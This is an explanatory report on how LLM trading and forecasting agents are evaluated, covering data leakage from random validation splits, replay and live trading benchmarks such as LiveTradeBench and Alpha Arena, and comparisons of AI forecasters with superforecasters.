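Information can also leak when developers use past data to improve an agent before its final test. They usually develop the agent on data from some days and check it on others, called validation days. With market data, choosing the validation days at random can put almost the same information in both sets, although random selection would be reasonable in many other fields.

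When an agent predicts returns over the next 20 trading days, its predictions on Monday and Tuesday cover 19 of the same days. If Monday is in the training data and Tuesday is in the validation data, the agent has already trained on most of the returns that determine Tuesday's outcome.

Everesteer, which tests AI agents on futures trading, found a large effect of this kind. Its agents had to predict how futures contracts (agreements to trade something later at a price fixed now) would rank by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days, using data with no names or dates. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders. In 26 of 28 runs, scores on random validation days exceeded scores on private test data by more than 0.2, according to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (December 2026).

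With validation days in chronological order, the median validation score across 115 runs was 0.009 below the score from four private test periods. When the instructions also required a gap between groups of days, no run's validation score was more than 0.049 above its private-test score. EconoTimes doesn't report whether the same agents were tested under each set of rules, so differences between agents may account for some of the improvement. The overlap between neighbouring days is still a convincing explanation for most of it, because the random splits inflated the scores so consistently.

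An error of 0.2 is large for a market forecast. In Wang's data, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the tone of headlines had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. The two tasks are different, but an error about ten times as large as that correlation could easily hide whether an agent has any forecasting ability.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) is a six-month record of deployed agents. After retractions and failed claims of their own, its researchers adopted a rule against random splits, among other methods. A chronological split also tests whether a pattern lasts, which is a separate problem from leakage. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved programs that made predictions from 2006 flight data. When the researchers applied 464 of these programs to a million flights from 2007, only about a third of the improvement remained.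 The original program scored slightly higher on the 2007 data than on the 2006 data, so the later year was not simply harder to predict. The researchers did not test why the gain shrank.

Even a chronological test becomes less informative if developers keep looking at it and adjusting their models. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026), researchers made their development choices on data from 2023 and 2024. They fixed their hypotheses and code before opening the test data, which began in January 2025, and opened it only once. They had used some of the same market data in unrelated trading research, but never with these models or to make choices for this study.

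The same precaution is harder to enforce when the agent does the research and can open files. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), crossing some barriers makes a run fail, while others, including the ban on reading market data from the test period, rely on instructions and a later search of the logs. The search found no violation of the ban, although one agent had read the scoring settings, which were already disclosed in the prompts. A log search can find only the kinds of access it looks for, so a barrier that makes the run fail is safer.

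### What the agents earned

With these precautions, the agents in rta-bench-1 were mediocre investors. The table compares each model's average percentage return across its blind runs with the returns of three simple strategies. The trend-following rule buys and sells based on moving averages of past prices.

| | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | -3.7 | 0.9 |
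| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | -8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | -5.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.6 | -1.6 | 10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | -5.9 | 67.4 |
| SPY | 12.1 | -18.6 | 17.2 |
| All 56 stocks equally | 11.4 | -12.4 | 40.1 |

Every model beat SPY in 2022, but that isn't necessarily evidence of skill. The agents had on average only 44% of their money in stocks that year, so they had less to lose when the market fell. Wang separated each return into alpha and exposure to four factors: the market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. For instance, if exposure added 7 points and alpha subtracted 2, exposure would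 account for 7 of the 9 points, or 78%.

A one-year run can detect only a large alpha. The typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14 points for a statistically significant result. The lack of one in any single run is therefore weak evidence that the agent had no skill. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from -4.7% to 0.1%. This suggests that the agents had little or no general ability to pick winning stocks.

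Two runs of the same model that differed only in their seed had returns 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily have ranked them wrongly. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by 5.4 points, so the seed, which determines the codes for the companies in a blind run, was probably not the main cause. The models' random choice of words is a likelier cause, although small software changes between some runs may also have contributed.

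The news was of little use to the agents. The five models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with positive headlines, but those headlines were almost unrelated to the following week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines, returns changed by -0.3 points, with an interval from -3.4 to +2.7. Giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies made no measurable difference either.

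The agents did follow instructions, however. A rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or unfavourable markets reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons. Such an agent could be useful for carrying out someone else's strategy even if it has no strategy of its own.

Wang is the sole author of these findings and also built the benchmark. The software and stored replies are public, which makes the scores easy to check, but Wang can't share the headlines under the news supplier's licence. The models tested were small to mid-sized, so the results don't show how the largest ones would have done. Each model answered once per decision, without tools or a long-term memory. An agent that could do its own research or use private data might do better.

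### Length against memory

The most direct way to stop models from relying on memory is to replay only months that came after their training data. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days, from March 3 to June 30, 2025. The agents saw recent news and the day's opening price, looked more closely at stocks of their choice, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Each model ran three times with different seeds.

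According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat an equal investment in all 20 stocks, but the results table shows that 8 of the 13 earned a higher return. The best model gained 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for the equal investment. All 13 also had smaller maximum drawdowns. Chen and colleagues do not separate alpha from factor exposure in these results, so holding cash could explain part of the smaller drawdowns, as it did in rta-bench-1.

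The choice of stocks affected the results more than the choice of model. Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, lost 4.6% with a list of five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with thirty. GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked near the bottom, lost 5.7%, gained 2.5% and lost 0.9% on the same three lists. The two models were at most 1.1 points apart on any list, while each model's return varied by about 8 points between lists.

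StockBench also stops protecting against memory once models are trained on data from its test period. Four of the six models that Wang tested have training cutoffs after June 2025, so they may have read about the whole StockBench period. Chen and colleagues plan to keep updating the data, but scores from a new period are not directly comparable with the old ones. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* points out that StockBench gives conflicting dates for two additional tests in other market regimes, which makes it unclear whether even the original models could have known about those periods.

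Wang describes FinSABER as a backtest of language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks and other traded assets. A test that long can include several booms and crashes, and it can detect much smaller differences in skill because the standard error of alpha shrinks with the square root of the test's length. If returns varied as much as they did in rta-bench-1, an agent would need an alpha of roughly 25 percentage points a year to be distinguishable from chance over StockBench's four months, but only a little over 3 points over 20 years. However, the models' training data covers most of those 20 years, so an alpha of 3 points could come from memory rather than skill.

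New models make this trade-off worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a training cutoff of June 2026, which leaves less than five months of rta-bench-1's data that it cannot have read about. Testers can wait for more data, or run the agent live in a test they cannot repeat. They can also use a model trained only on text from before the test period, but this does not help anyone who wants to evaluate an existing commercial model.

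*FORESIGHT-9* (2026) avoids the problem by giving agents real market data up to July 15, 2026, and then having them trade along one of nine artificial price paths. A model trained before a path was written cannot have read about it, and testers can reuse the same path with every new model, at least until the paths end up in training data. The designers intend the paths as stress scenarios, not forecasts, so an agent's return on them is not an estimate of what it would earn in a real market.

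## Live trading tests

An agent in a live trading test cannot have memorized the outcome, because the outcome does not exist yet when the agent decides. However, the tester can never repeat a day, and must settle in advance several design questions that may affect the result as much as the choice of model.

### Feeds, clocks and accounts

LiveTradeBench, the test in which language models manage US shares and Polymarket bets, takes share prices from a public data service, betting prices from Polymarket and headlines from Google News. For each decision, it provides news from the previous three days but not from the day itself. Yu and colleagues chose this window to reduce leaks, which can occur even in a live test if the testing software fills an order at a price from before the news.

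News can also arrive late. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test called Agent Market Arena, in which a language model summarizes each day's news so that repeated stories don't count twice. Two people checked summaries for 20 days of share news and 20 days of cryptocurrency news, and found several cases where the link was current but the article was one or two days old.

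All the agents have to decide at the same time, since one that decides later has more information. LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena use daily decisions. Alpha Arena, a contest with real money, asked its models for a decision roughly every two to three minutes, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. Taking a minute to answer doesn't hurt a model that trades daily, but when decisions are two minutes apart, the price may have moved before its order arrives.

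The harness also determines what an agent can express. LiveTradeBench accepts a percentage for each asset, while Agent Market Arena accepts only buy, sell or hold. Qian and colleagues turn these three answers into a number w, which is 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold, and calculate the day's return as

rₜ = wₜ (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) / Pₜ₋₁

where P is the price. They describe "hold" as keeping the current position, but in the formula it earns nothing, as if the agent had sold everything. If the software follows the formula, an agent that buys on Monday and holds for the rest of a rising week gets credit only for the first day.

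The agent keeps the same account throughout the test, and nobody adds money or resets the balance. Early mistakes can therefore hurt later results, which doesn't happen in fixed benchmarks. Technical failures are also permanent. If the news feed breaks down on a Thursday, the tester can't fairly rerun that day a week later, because its outcome is already known.

### The price an order gets

In paper trading, the tester has to decide the price at which an imaginary order is filled. Testers usually assume that the agent gets the quoted price and that its order is too small to move it. In a thinly traded betting market, that assumption can be wrong even for an order of about a hundred dollars.

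Suppose the cheapest sellers of a betting contract offer 200 at 10 cents, the next 300 at 12 cents and the next 500 at 15 cents. A paper account that buys 1,000 contracts at the quoted price of 10 cents pays 100 dollars. A real buyer would use up the cheaper offers first and pay 20 + 36 + 75 = 131 dollars. LiveTradeBench gives each agent 500 imaginary dollars for betting, so an order this size would be ordinary.

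Even a very small order has a cost, because the price for buying is higher than the price for selling. LiveTradeBench leaves out this gap, called the spread, as well as trading fees. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate returns, especially for agents that trade often. One of their sample prompts lists a bet on a US recession in 2025 at 5 cents for yes and 93 cents for no. One side must eventually pay a dollar, so anyone who bought both at these prices would make 2 cents without risk. The real buying prices were therefore probably higher. If yes actually cost 2 cents more, a buyer would have paid 7 cents for a contract that the benchmark priced at 5.

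The assumption is weaker when many agents act on the same news. On October 13, 2025, most of the 21 models in LiveTradeBench switched from no to yes on a bet about a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire after two optimistic news stories. The harness filled each agent's order without accounting for the other 20 agents. With real money, they would have competed for the same contracts, and the last to buy would have paid the most.

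Real orders replace a simulation's assumed prices with actual ones, but only for the amount traded. A profit on 10,000 dollars does not show that the same strategy would work with 10 million. An agent can also exploit unrealistic fills in a simulation.

### Fifty days in two markets

LiveTradeBench ran for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Every model received the same instructions and started with 1,000 simulated dollars for trading 15 large US stocks and 500 for trading ten Polymarket contracts. At each step, it chose what fraction of its money to hold in each asset, including cash. The fractions could not be negative and had to add up to 1.

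The harness first values the agent's existing holdings qₜⁱ at the next prices pₜ₊₁ⁱ, then buys and sells until the holdings match the requested percentages:

vₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ qₜⁱ pₜ₊₁ⁱ

qₜ₊₁ⁱ = aₜⁱ vₜ₊₁ / pₜ₊₁ⁱ

Suppose an agent has 600 dollars in cash and four shares worth 100 dollars each, and asks to hold half the account's value in shares. If the price rises to 110 dollars before the harness trades, the account is worth 1,040 dollars, and the agent ends up with 520 dollars in shares, or about 4.73 shares. The account is still worth 1,040 dollars after the purchase because the equations leave out trading costs. If an agent traded a fifth of its portfolio every day at a cost of 0.1% of each trade, it would lose about 1% to trading costs over the 50 days.

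That would matter for the ranking in shares, where the results were close. All 21 models made money, with returns from 1.8% for a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On Polymarket, only four made money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 20.5%, the median model lost 22.4%, and the same version of Qwen3 lost 57.6%. Betting contracts produce wide swings because many are cheap, so a fall from 5 cents to 3 is a loss of 40%.

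The gains in shares are weak evidence of skill. Yu and colleagues prompted the agents to try to beat a simple standard, such as an equal investment in every asset, but do not report what that investment would have earned. If the 15 shares rose by 4% on average, 14 of the 21 models did worse than an investor who put the same amount into each share and held them all.

Success in one market did not carry over to the other. GPT-4.1 lost 33.7% on Polymarket, and across all the models the correlation between Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero. DeepSeek-R1 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.14 on Polymarket even though it lost 13.2%. Its daily returns were positive on average, but the large gains and losses combined to shrink the account, as in the gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6.

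Yu and colleagues also conclude that models designed for long reasoning gained no advantage and traded more erratically, though their own results are less clear. OpenAI's o3, one of the three reasoning models they name, earned 6.0% on shares, the second-best result of all. The other two did slightly worse in both markets than the most closely related non-reasoning models, but each model ran only once.

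### Trading returns and chat rankings

LMArena ranks language models by visitors' votes on which of two answers is better. Yu and colleagues found that LMArena scores had a rank correlation of 0.054 with returns on shares and −0.38 with returns on Polymarket. They describe this as a gap between general ability and performance in a changing market.

These correlations can be interpreted in other ways. With 21 models, a measured correlation of 0.054 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. If there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.38 about one time in eleven. Several of the models also come from the same company and probably behave similarly, so they provide less evidence than 21 unrelated models would. Luck also strongly affects a 50-day return, so even a perfect measure of trading skill might have correlated only weakly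 with the results.

The finding is still useful in practice, because it means LMArena's chat rankings would not have helped someone choose among these models for a trading job. The correlation with LMArena does not show whether LiveTradeBench's own ranking would have been a better guide to the following 50 days.

### Replaying decisions late

An agent that ignores the market and chooses at random should do equally well if someone carries out its decisions a few days late. An agent that responds to current conditions should do worse. Yu and colleagues used this idea to check whether their agents were merely guessing. They took the holdings from k days earlier and calculated what those would have earned on day t:

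rₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σᵢ qₜ₋ₖⁱ (pₜ₊₁ⁱ − pₜⁱ) / Σᵢ qₜ₋ₖⁱ pₜⁱ

With a delay of two days, for example, Wednesday's return comes from Monday's holdings. Compounding the daily figures gives a cumulative return CR⁽ᵏ⁾, and the effect of the delay is

Δₖ = CR⁽ᵏ⁾ − CR⁽⁰⁾

A negative value means the delay cost money. Yu and colleagues tried delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. On Polymarket, the average return fell by about 2% as the delay grew. The effect on shares was much smaller, and a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03%. They conclude that the agents do not act randomly and that delays systematically harm performance.

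The Polymarket results suggest that fresh decisions contained some useful information that stale ones had lost, but the benefit was small compared with the average loss of 22%. The evidence for shares is too weak to support the same conclusion.

Losing money when prices are delayed does not prove that an agent adapts, either. The delay test detects the use of recent information, but adapting to a non-stationary environment also requires the agent to change how it uses that information. For example, if price rises tend to last for a day or two, a rule that always buys whatever rose yesterday will pass the test, because it does better with today's prices than with last week's. But the rule never changes, so it will keep buying yesterday's winners after this stops being profitable.

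The formula also has an arithmetic problem. As printed, it compounds returns from day k to day T−k−1, where T is the length of the test, so a 16-day delay leaves 18 of the 50 days. The shorter period lowers returns in a market where nearly all agents gain, even if the delay does no harm, and offsets some of the harm in a market where most agents lose. Unless Yu and colleagues compared the same days in their calculations, Δₖ mixes the effect of the delay with the effect of a shorter test.

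A stronger check would compare each agent with a portfolio that holds the agent's average allocation throughout the test. Any advantage over that portfolio would have to come from when the agent changed its allocation. Repeating the comparison separately for rising and falling markets would show whether the agent's timing helped in both.

Yu and colleagues also had a language model label the reasons agents gave for their decisions. The most common reason was news, but the agents' stated reasons may differ from what influenced them. In the replay rta-bench-1, removing the headlines made no measurable difference to returns.

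### Changing the model, the market or the agent

Other live tests vary different parts of the setup. According to Qian and colleagues, DeepFund places different models in one fixed team of cooperating agents. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varies the model and the market, and makes the agents search for their own information. Agent Market Arena combines five models with four agent designs.

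| Test | What varies | Assets | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFund | Model | Five US shares | 24 days |
| LiveTradeBench | Model and market | 15 US shares; ten betting contracts | 50 trading days |
| AI-Trader | Model and market | Shares in the Nasdaq-100; 50 Shanghai shares; ten cryptocurrencies | Just over five weeks for shares, two weeks for cryptocurrencies |
| Agent Market Arena | Model and agent design | Tesla, BioMarin, Bitcoin, Ethereum | Two months |

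Qian and colleagues report that DeepFund's results followed similar trends whichever model was used. They take this as a sign that the agent design drives the decisions, and they built Agent Market Arena partly to investigate this. But with only 24 decisions per stock, the similar trends could also come from the stocks themselves, since a change in Apple's price affects the returns of every agent that owns it.

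In AI-Trader, three of the six models beat a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100. MiniMax-M2 gained 9.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 8.4%, while the fund gained 1.9%. No model beat the index in Shanghai. In cryptocurrencies, only DeepSeek-V3.1 beat the index, losing 12.2% while the index lost 14.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents earn extra returns more easily in highly liquid markets, where large orders hardly move prices. But they observed each market for only a few weeks, under one set of conditions, so it is hard to tell whether the type of market or the events of those weeks explain the results. All six portfolios of US shares were also more volatile than the fund, so some of the extra return may have come from taking more risk.

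Two live tests, LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader, covered October 10, 2025, when US shares fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. In LiveTradeBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the day's worst performers. In AI-Trader, the same model found the news during trading, cut its technology shares from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%, raised some cash and avoided part of the loss.

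The harness is a likely reason for the difference. AI-Trader let its agents search the web and trade US shares every hour, while LiveTradeBench showed its agents no news from the same day and let them trade once. Chance could also explain the difference, since the comparison covers only one day and one run in each test. Two weeks later in AI-Trader, DeepSeek-V3.1 relied on a single news report about Chinese shares and missed a rise, having moved into banks and energy companies.

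AI-Trader may not have been live throughout. Fan and colleagues describe search and price tools that filter results by the "current simulated time". A purely live test would not need simulated time, so some runs may have been replays of very recent days. If so, they relied on the filter to keep later news from the agents.

Agent Market Arena claims that an agent's design matters more than the model inside it. One of its four designs, HedgeFundAgent, strongly affects that comparison. It has sixteen specialised agents that imitate well-known investors and report to two managers. Its returns were the same to two decimal places with all five models: −29.15% on Tesla, 23.70% on BioMarin, −9.09% on Bitcoin and 39.66% on Ethereum. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to the pooling of many agents' opinions. Pooling would reduce the differences between models, but it is unlikely to remove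 them in four separate markets. It is more likely that the model had no influence on the trades, which were persistent bets on falling prices.

The results for the other three designs are less one-sided. On Tesla, changing the model shifted a given design's return by 29 to 61 percentage points, while changing the design shifted a given model's return by 27 to 80 points. Both clearly matter, but without repeated runs it is impossible to tell how much of either shift was chance.

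Qian and colleagues also state that the agents consistently outperformed buying an asset and holding it, but their results table does not support this. Of the 80 combinations of model, design and asset, 23 beat buying and holding, and ten of those were HedgeFundAgent's repeated results. Sixteen of the 23 were in BioMarin, whose price fell, so an agent could beat holding the stock by staying out of it. None of the 20 Tesla combinations did as well as holding the stock, which rose by 46.9%.

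### Alpha Arena

The start-up Nof1 organised Alpha Arena, a trading test that uses real money, to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with little guidance and no special training. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that models have already learned many fixed tests from their training data, and that testing them in real, competitive environments solves this problem.

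The first season began on October 18, 2025, and lasted just over two weeks. Six models each received 10,000 dollars to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies, and could bet on rises or falls. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the models saw market data but no news, and could take positions worth up to 20 times the money behind them. At that limit, a 5% price move in the wrong direction wipes out that money.

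| Model | Final balance in dollars |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12,231 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,445 |
| Grok 4 | 4,208 |
| GPT-5 | 4,126 |

These balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which cites Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Together the models lost about 30% of the money. Sina's balances for the two winners match ForkLog's almost to the dollar, but its losses for the other four differ. For example, Sina reports a 31% loss for Claude, while ForkLog's figure implies 42%. A different closing time is an unlikely explanation, because it should have changed the winners' balances too. The trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone could check which figures are right by reconstructing the accounts.

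The models behaved very differently under the same prompt. Qwen3-Max made 43 trades and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238. AI World notes that Grok and Gemini tended to bet on falling prices, while Sina reports that Claude almost never did. Sina also points out that the experiment can't separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of the prompt's risk rules. Nof1 itself found that small changes in the prompt's wording could change how often a model traded, how much it invested and whether it bet on rising or falling prices.

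The next contests, called Season 1.5, began on November 20, 2025, and lasted about two weeks. There were now eight models, including Kimi K2 and one that ForkLog described as a secret model from a leading laboratory. Each model received $10,000 in each of four contests, or $320,000 in total. One contest served as a baseline, one enforced a defensive style, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one allowed high leverage. Sina explains that the models traded digital tokens that follow the share prices of six companies and the Nasdaq index, though most reports describe the assets as US technology shares. The tokens can be harder to trade than the shares and follow different settlement rules.

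Business Standard reported that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest that showed rivals' performance. Sina reports that it gained 34.6% there and 12.1% over all four contests. Grok made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. If each trade were worth $2,000 and carried a 0.05% fee, or $1, Qwen would have spent 14% of its starting money on fees and Grok less than 2%. The actual trade sizes and fees may have been quite different, but an agent that trades a hundred times a day needs large gains before fees just to break even.

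Sina presents the four contests as a controlled experiment. Unlike the first season, they allow comparisons between prompts. But each model ran only once per contest, so nobody can tell whether Grok traded so little because it could see its rivals' results.

Azhang told Business Standard that language models cannot make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and data around them. He said they mistime trades, choose the wrong amounts and trade too often. The results are consistent with this, but Nof1 plans to sell a system for building trading agents, so it benefits if people believe that a model alone isn't enough.

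A second season was still in preparation in late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 intends to run the contest for longer, add web search, longer reasoning and more comparisons, and enter its own models. An investor announced on Business Wire that a consumer platform with Nof1's models would follow the season. Nof1 would then be setting the rules of a contest that also advertises its product, which makes the public record of trades more important.

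Models have also done poorly in contests other than Alpha Arena. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests of this kind, and Business Standard reports that the median model made money in only two. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but that is likely with enough contestants, even if none has any skill. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, by magis, describes the results so far as "indistinguishable from random".

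The main reason not to generalise too far is in that post's title. Someone with a profitable agent has every reason to keep it out of public contests, where others could copy it. Agents in these contests also have less research and slower execution than a large fund. The contests are good evidence that giving a general-purpose model some money and a short prompt is a bad investment strategy, but much weaker evidence about what the best private systems can do.

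### A day happens once

LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days, and later models can be tested on that period only by replay, with the risk that their training data already covers it. Scores from two live seasons are not comparable, because a 5% gain in a rising market may take less skill than a 2% loss in a crash. One way around this is to keep old agents running beside new ones, so that each new model can be compared with at least some earlier ones over the same days. Qian and colleagues intend Agent Market Arena to run indefinitely, which would make this possible if the companies behind the old models keep them available.

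Business Standard suggests that contests with real money tend to be short partly because the agents mostly lose. A short contest limits the losses but makes it harder to distinguish skill from luck.

Live tests can also put other people's money at risk. Unlike a simulated order, a real one can move a price that others rely on, particularly in a thin market or when the agent is trading with borrowed money. Sina mentions that hedge funds worry about agents that keep adding to a losing position, or that follow one another into a rush to sell. Alpha Arena's accounts were probably too small to do much damage of this kind, and for the same reason testers could learn little from them about how a market reacts to an agent. To observe that reaction, a tester has to place orders large enough to affect other traders, who have not agreed to take part in a test.

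Testers can reduce the danger by limiting account size and borrowing, and by giving a person the power to stop the agent. But stopping the agent to prevent harm also ends the measurement, often when the agent's behaviour would be most informative. The rules of Alpha Arena's first season prohibited human intervention so that the results would reflect only the models' decisions.

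## Live forecasting tests

Testers can evaluate an agent live without putting money at risk by asking it for the probabilities of future events, instead of having it place orders, and then waiting to see which events happen. The market is still useful as a source of questions and a standard of comparison.

### From question to score

The organiser issues questions about unresolved events, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. The agent looks for relevant information and states a probability. Once the answer is known, the organiser scores the forecast.

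ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 questions every two weeks. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from public statistics. One dataset question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025, than in an average 30-day period over the previous year.

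ForecastBench has two leaderboards because the harness can matter as much as the model. The baseline leaderboard gives every model a simple prompt and no tools, while the tournament leaderboard allows any harness. Results from a competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026 also suggest that the harness matters. Metaculus entered dozens of its own bots, which ran different models with nearly the same prompt and a supply of news. None reached the top ten of 173 entrants. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, though its maker's description doesn't show which of these features helped.

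### Why honesty pays

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − x)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market price implies 0.6. If the event happens, the agent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the market scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the agent scores 0.49 and the market scores 0.36. The result of a single question is therefore weak evidence of which forecast was better.

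Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out the standard argument that an agent gets the best expected score by saying what it believes. If the event has probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent can't change the last term, and the squared difference before it is zero only when p equals q. An agent that believes 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 if it says 0.7, and 0.25 if it says 0.9. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

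The error has to be squared to reward honest forecasts. If the score were the distance between p and x, an agent that believed the probability was 0.7 would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but a better (lower) score of 0.30 from reporting 1.

### Hard months and easy months

The term q(1 − q) is also the best expected score anyone could achieve on a question. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. A mediocre model tested on near-certainties can therefore get a better (lower) Brier score than an excellent model tested on close elections. This doesn't matter if both models answer the same questions, but models released a year apart will usually have answered different ones.

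ForecastBench deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjusted score for question i as

(pᵢ − xᵢ)² − γᵢ + γ̄

where γᵢ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is a reference average. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price itself. In the example above it is 0.16, so if the average difficulty is 0.10, the agent's 0.09 becomes 0.03. An agent that scored 0.03 on an easy question, where the market scored 0.01, would get an adjusted score of 0.12.

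Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty together with the forecasters' skill. A question counts as hard if forecasters did worse on it than they usually do.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores into a Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)). Always forecasting 0.5 scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. For a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |p − x|), which is not strictly proper and can reward exaggeration. The Institute conceded that the index is not strictly proper after a reader pointed it out, but said the ranking was unaffected. Taking a square root doesn't change the order of the averages, and the incentive to exaggerate should be tiny when the average covers hundreds of questions.

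A more practical problem is that index values from different dates still aren't comparable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that the human experts' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their two-year-old forecasts had not changed. The index fell because the average difficulty of the whole collection of questions (γ̄ in the formula) had risen by 37%.

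### Models against superforecasters

The human experts on ForecastBench are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. They extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

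Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. The top system, built by the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce an overall gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

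These tests could not detect a difference, but one may still exist. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved. Leading AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. One way this adjustment could mislead is that forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on questions where the market is uncertain, so a different mix of questions could favour one side. Dominus checked this and found a negligible effect on the superforecasters' score.

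Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. It adds that the dataset questions were new to them, whereas AI developers now know the question types and data sources and can prepare for them. Both objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial reason to defend their record. The second objection applies less to market questions, which often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove much of the need to extrapolate.

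People and bots answer the same questions in Metaculus's seasonal Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won for the first time on September 5, 2026, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

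The Cup rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably helps a program that can check the news at any hour. Its human entrants also may not be the best available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

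Metaculus runs a stricter comparison with ten professional forecasters, whose predictions it hides from the bots. In the spring 2026 round, it selected the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the questions being compared. For yes-or-no questions, it used each team's median forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the following round by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The p-value was 0.935, so the data are compatible with no difference. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

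Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot in the summer. Together with the ForecastBench results, this suggests that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though perhaps not better. The Cup result alone would be weak evidence for this, since one winner out of hundreds may owe a lot to luck.

### The price as an answer key

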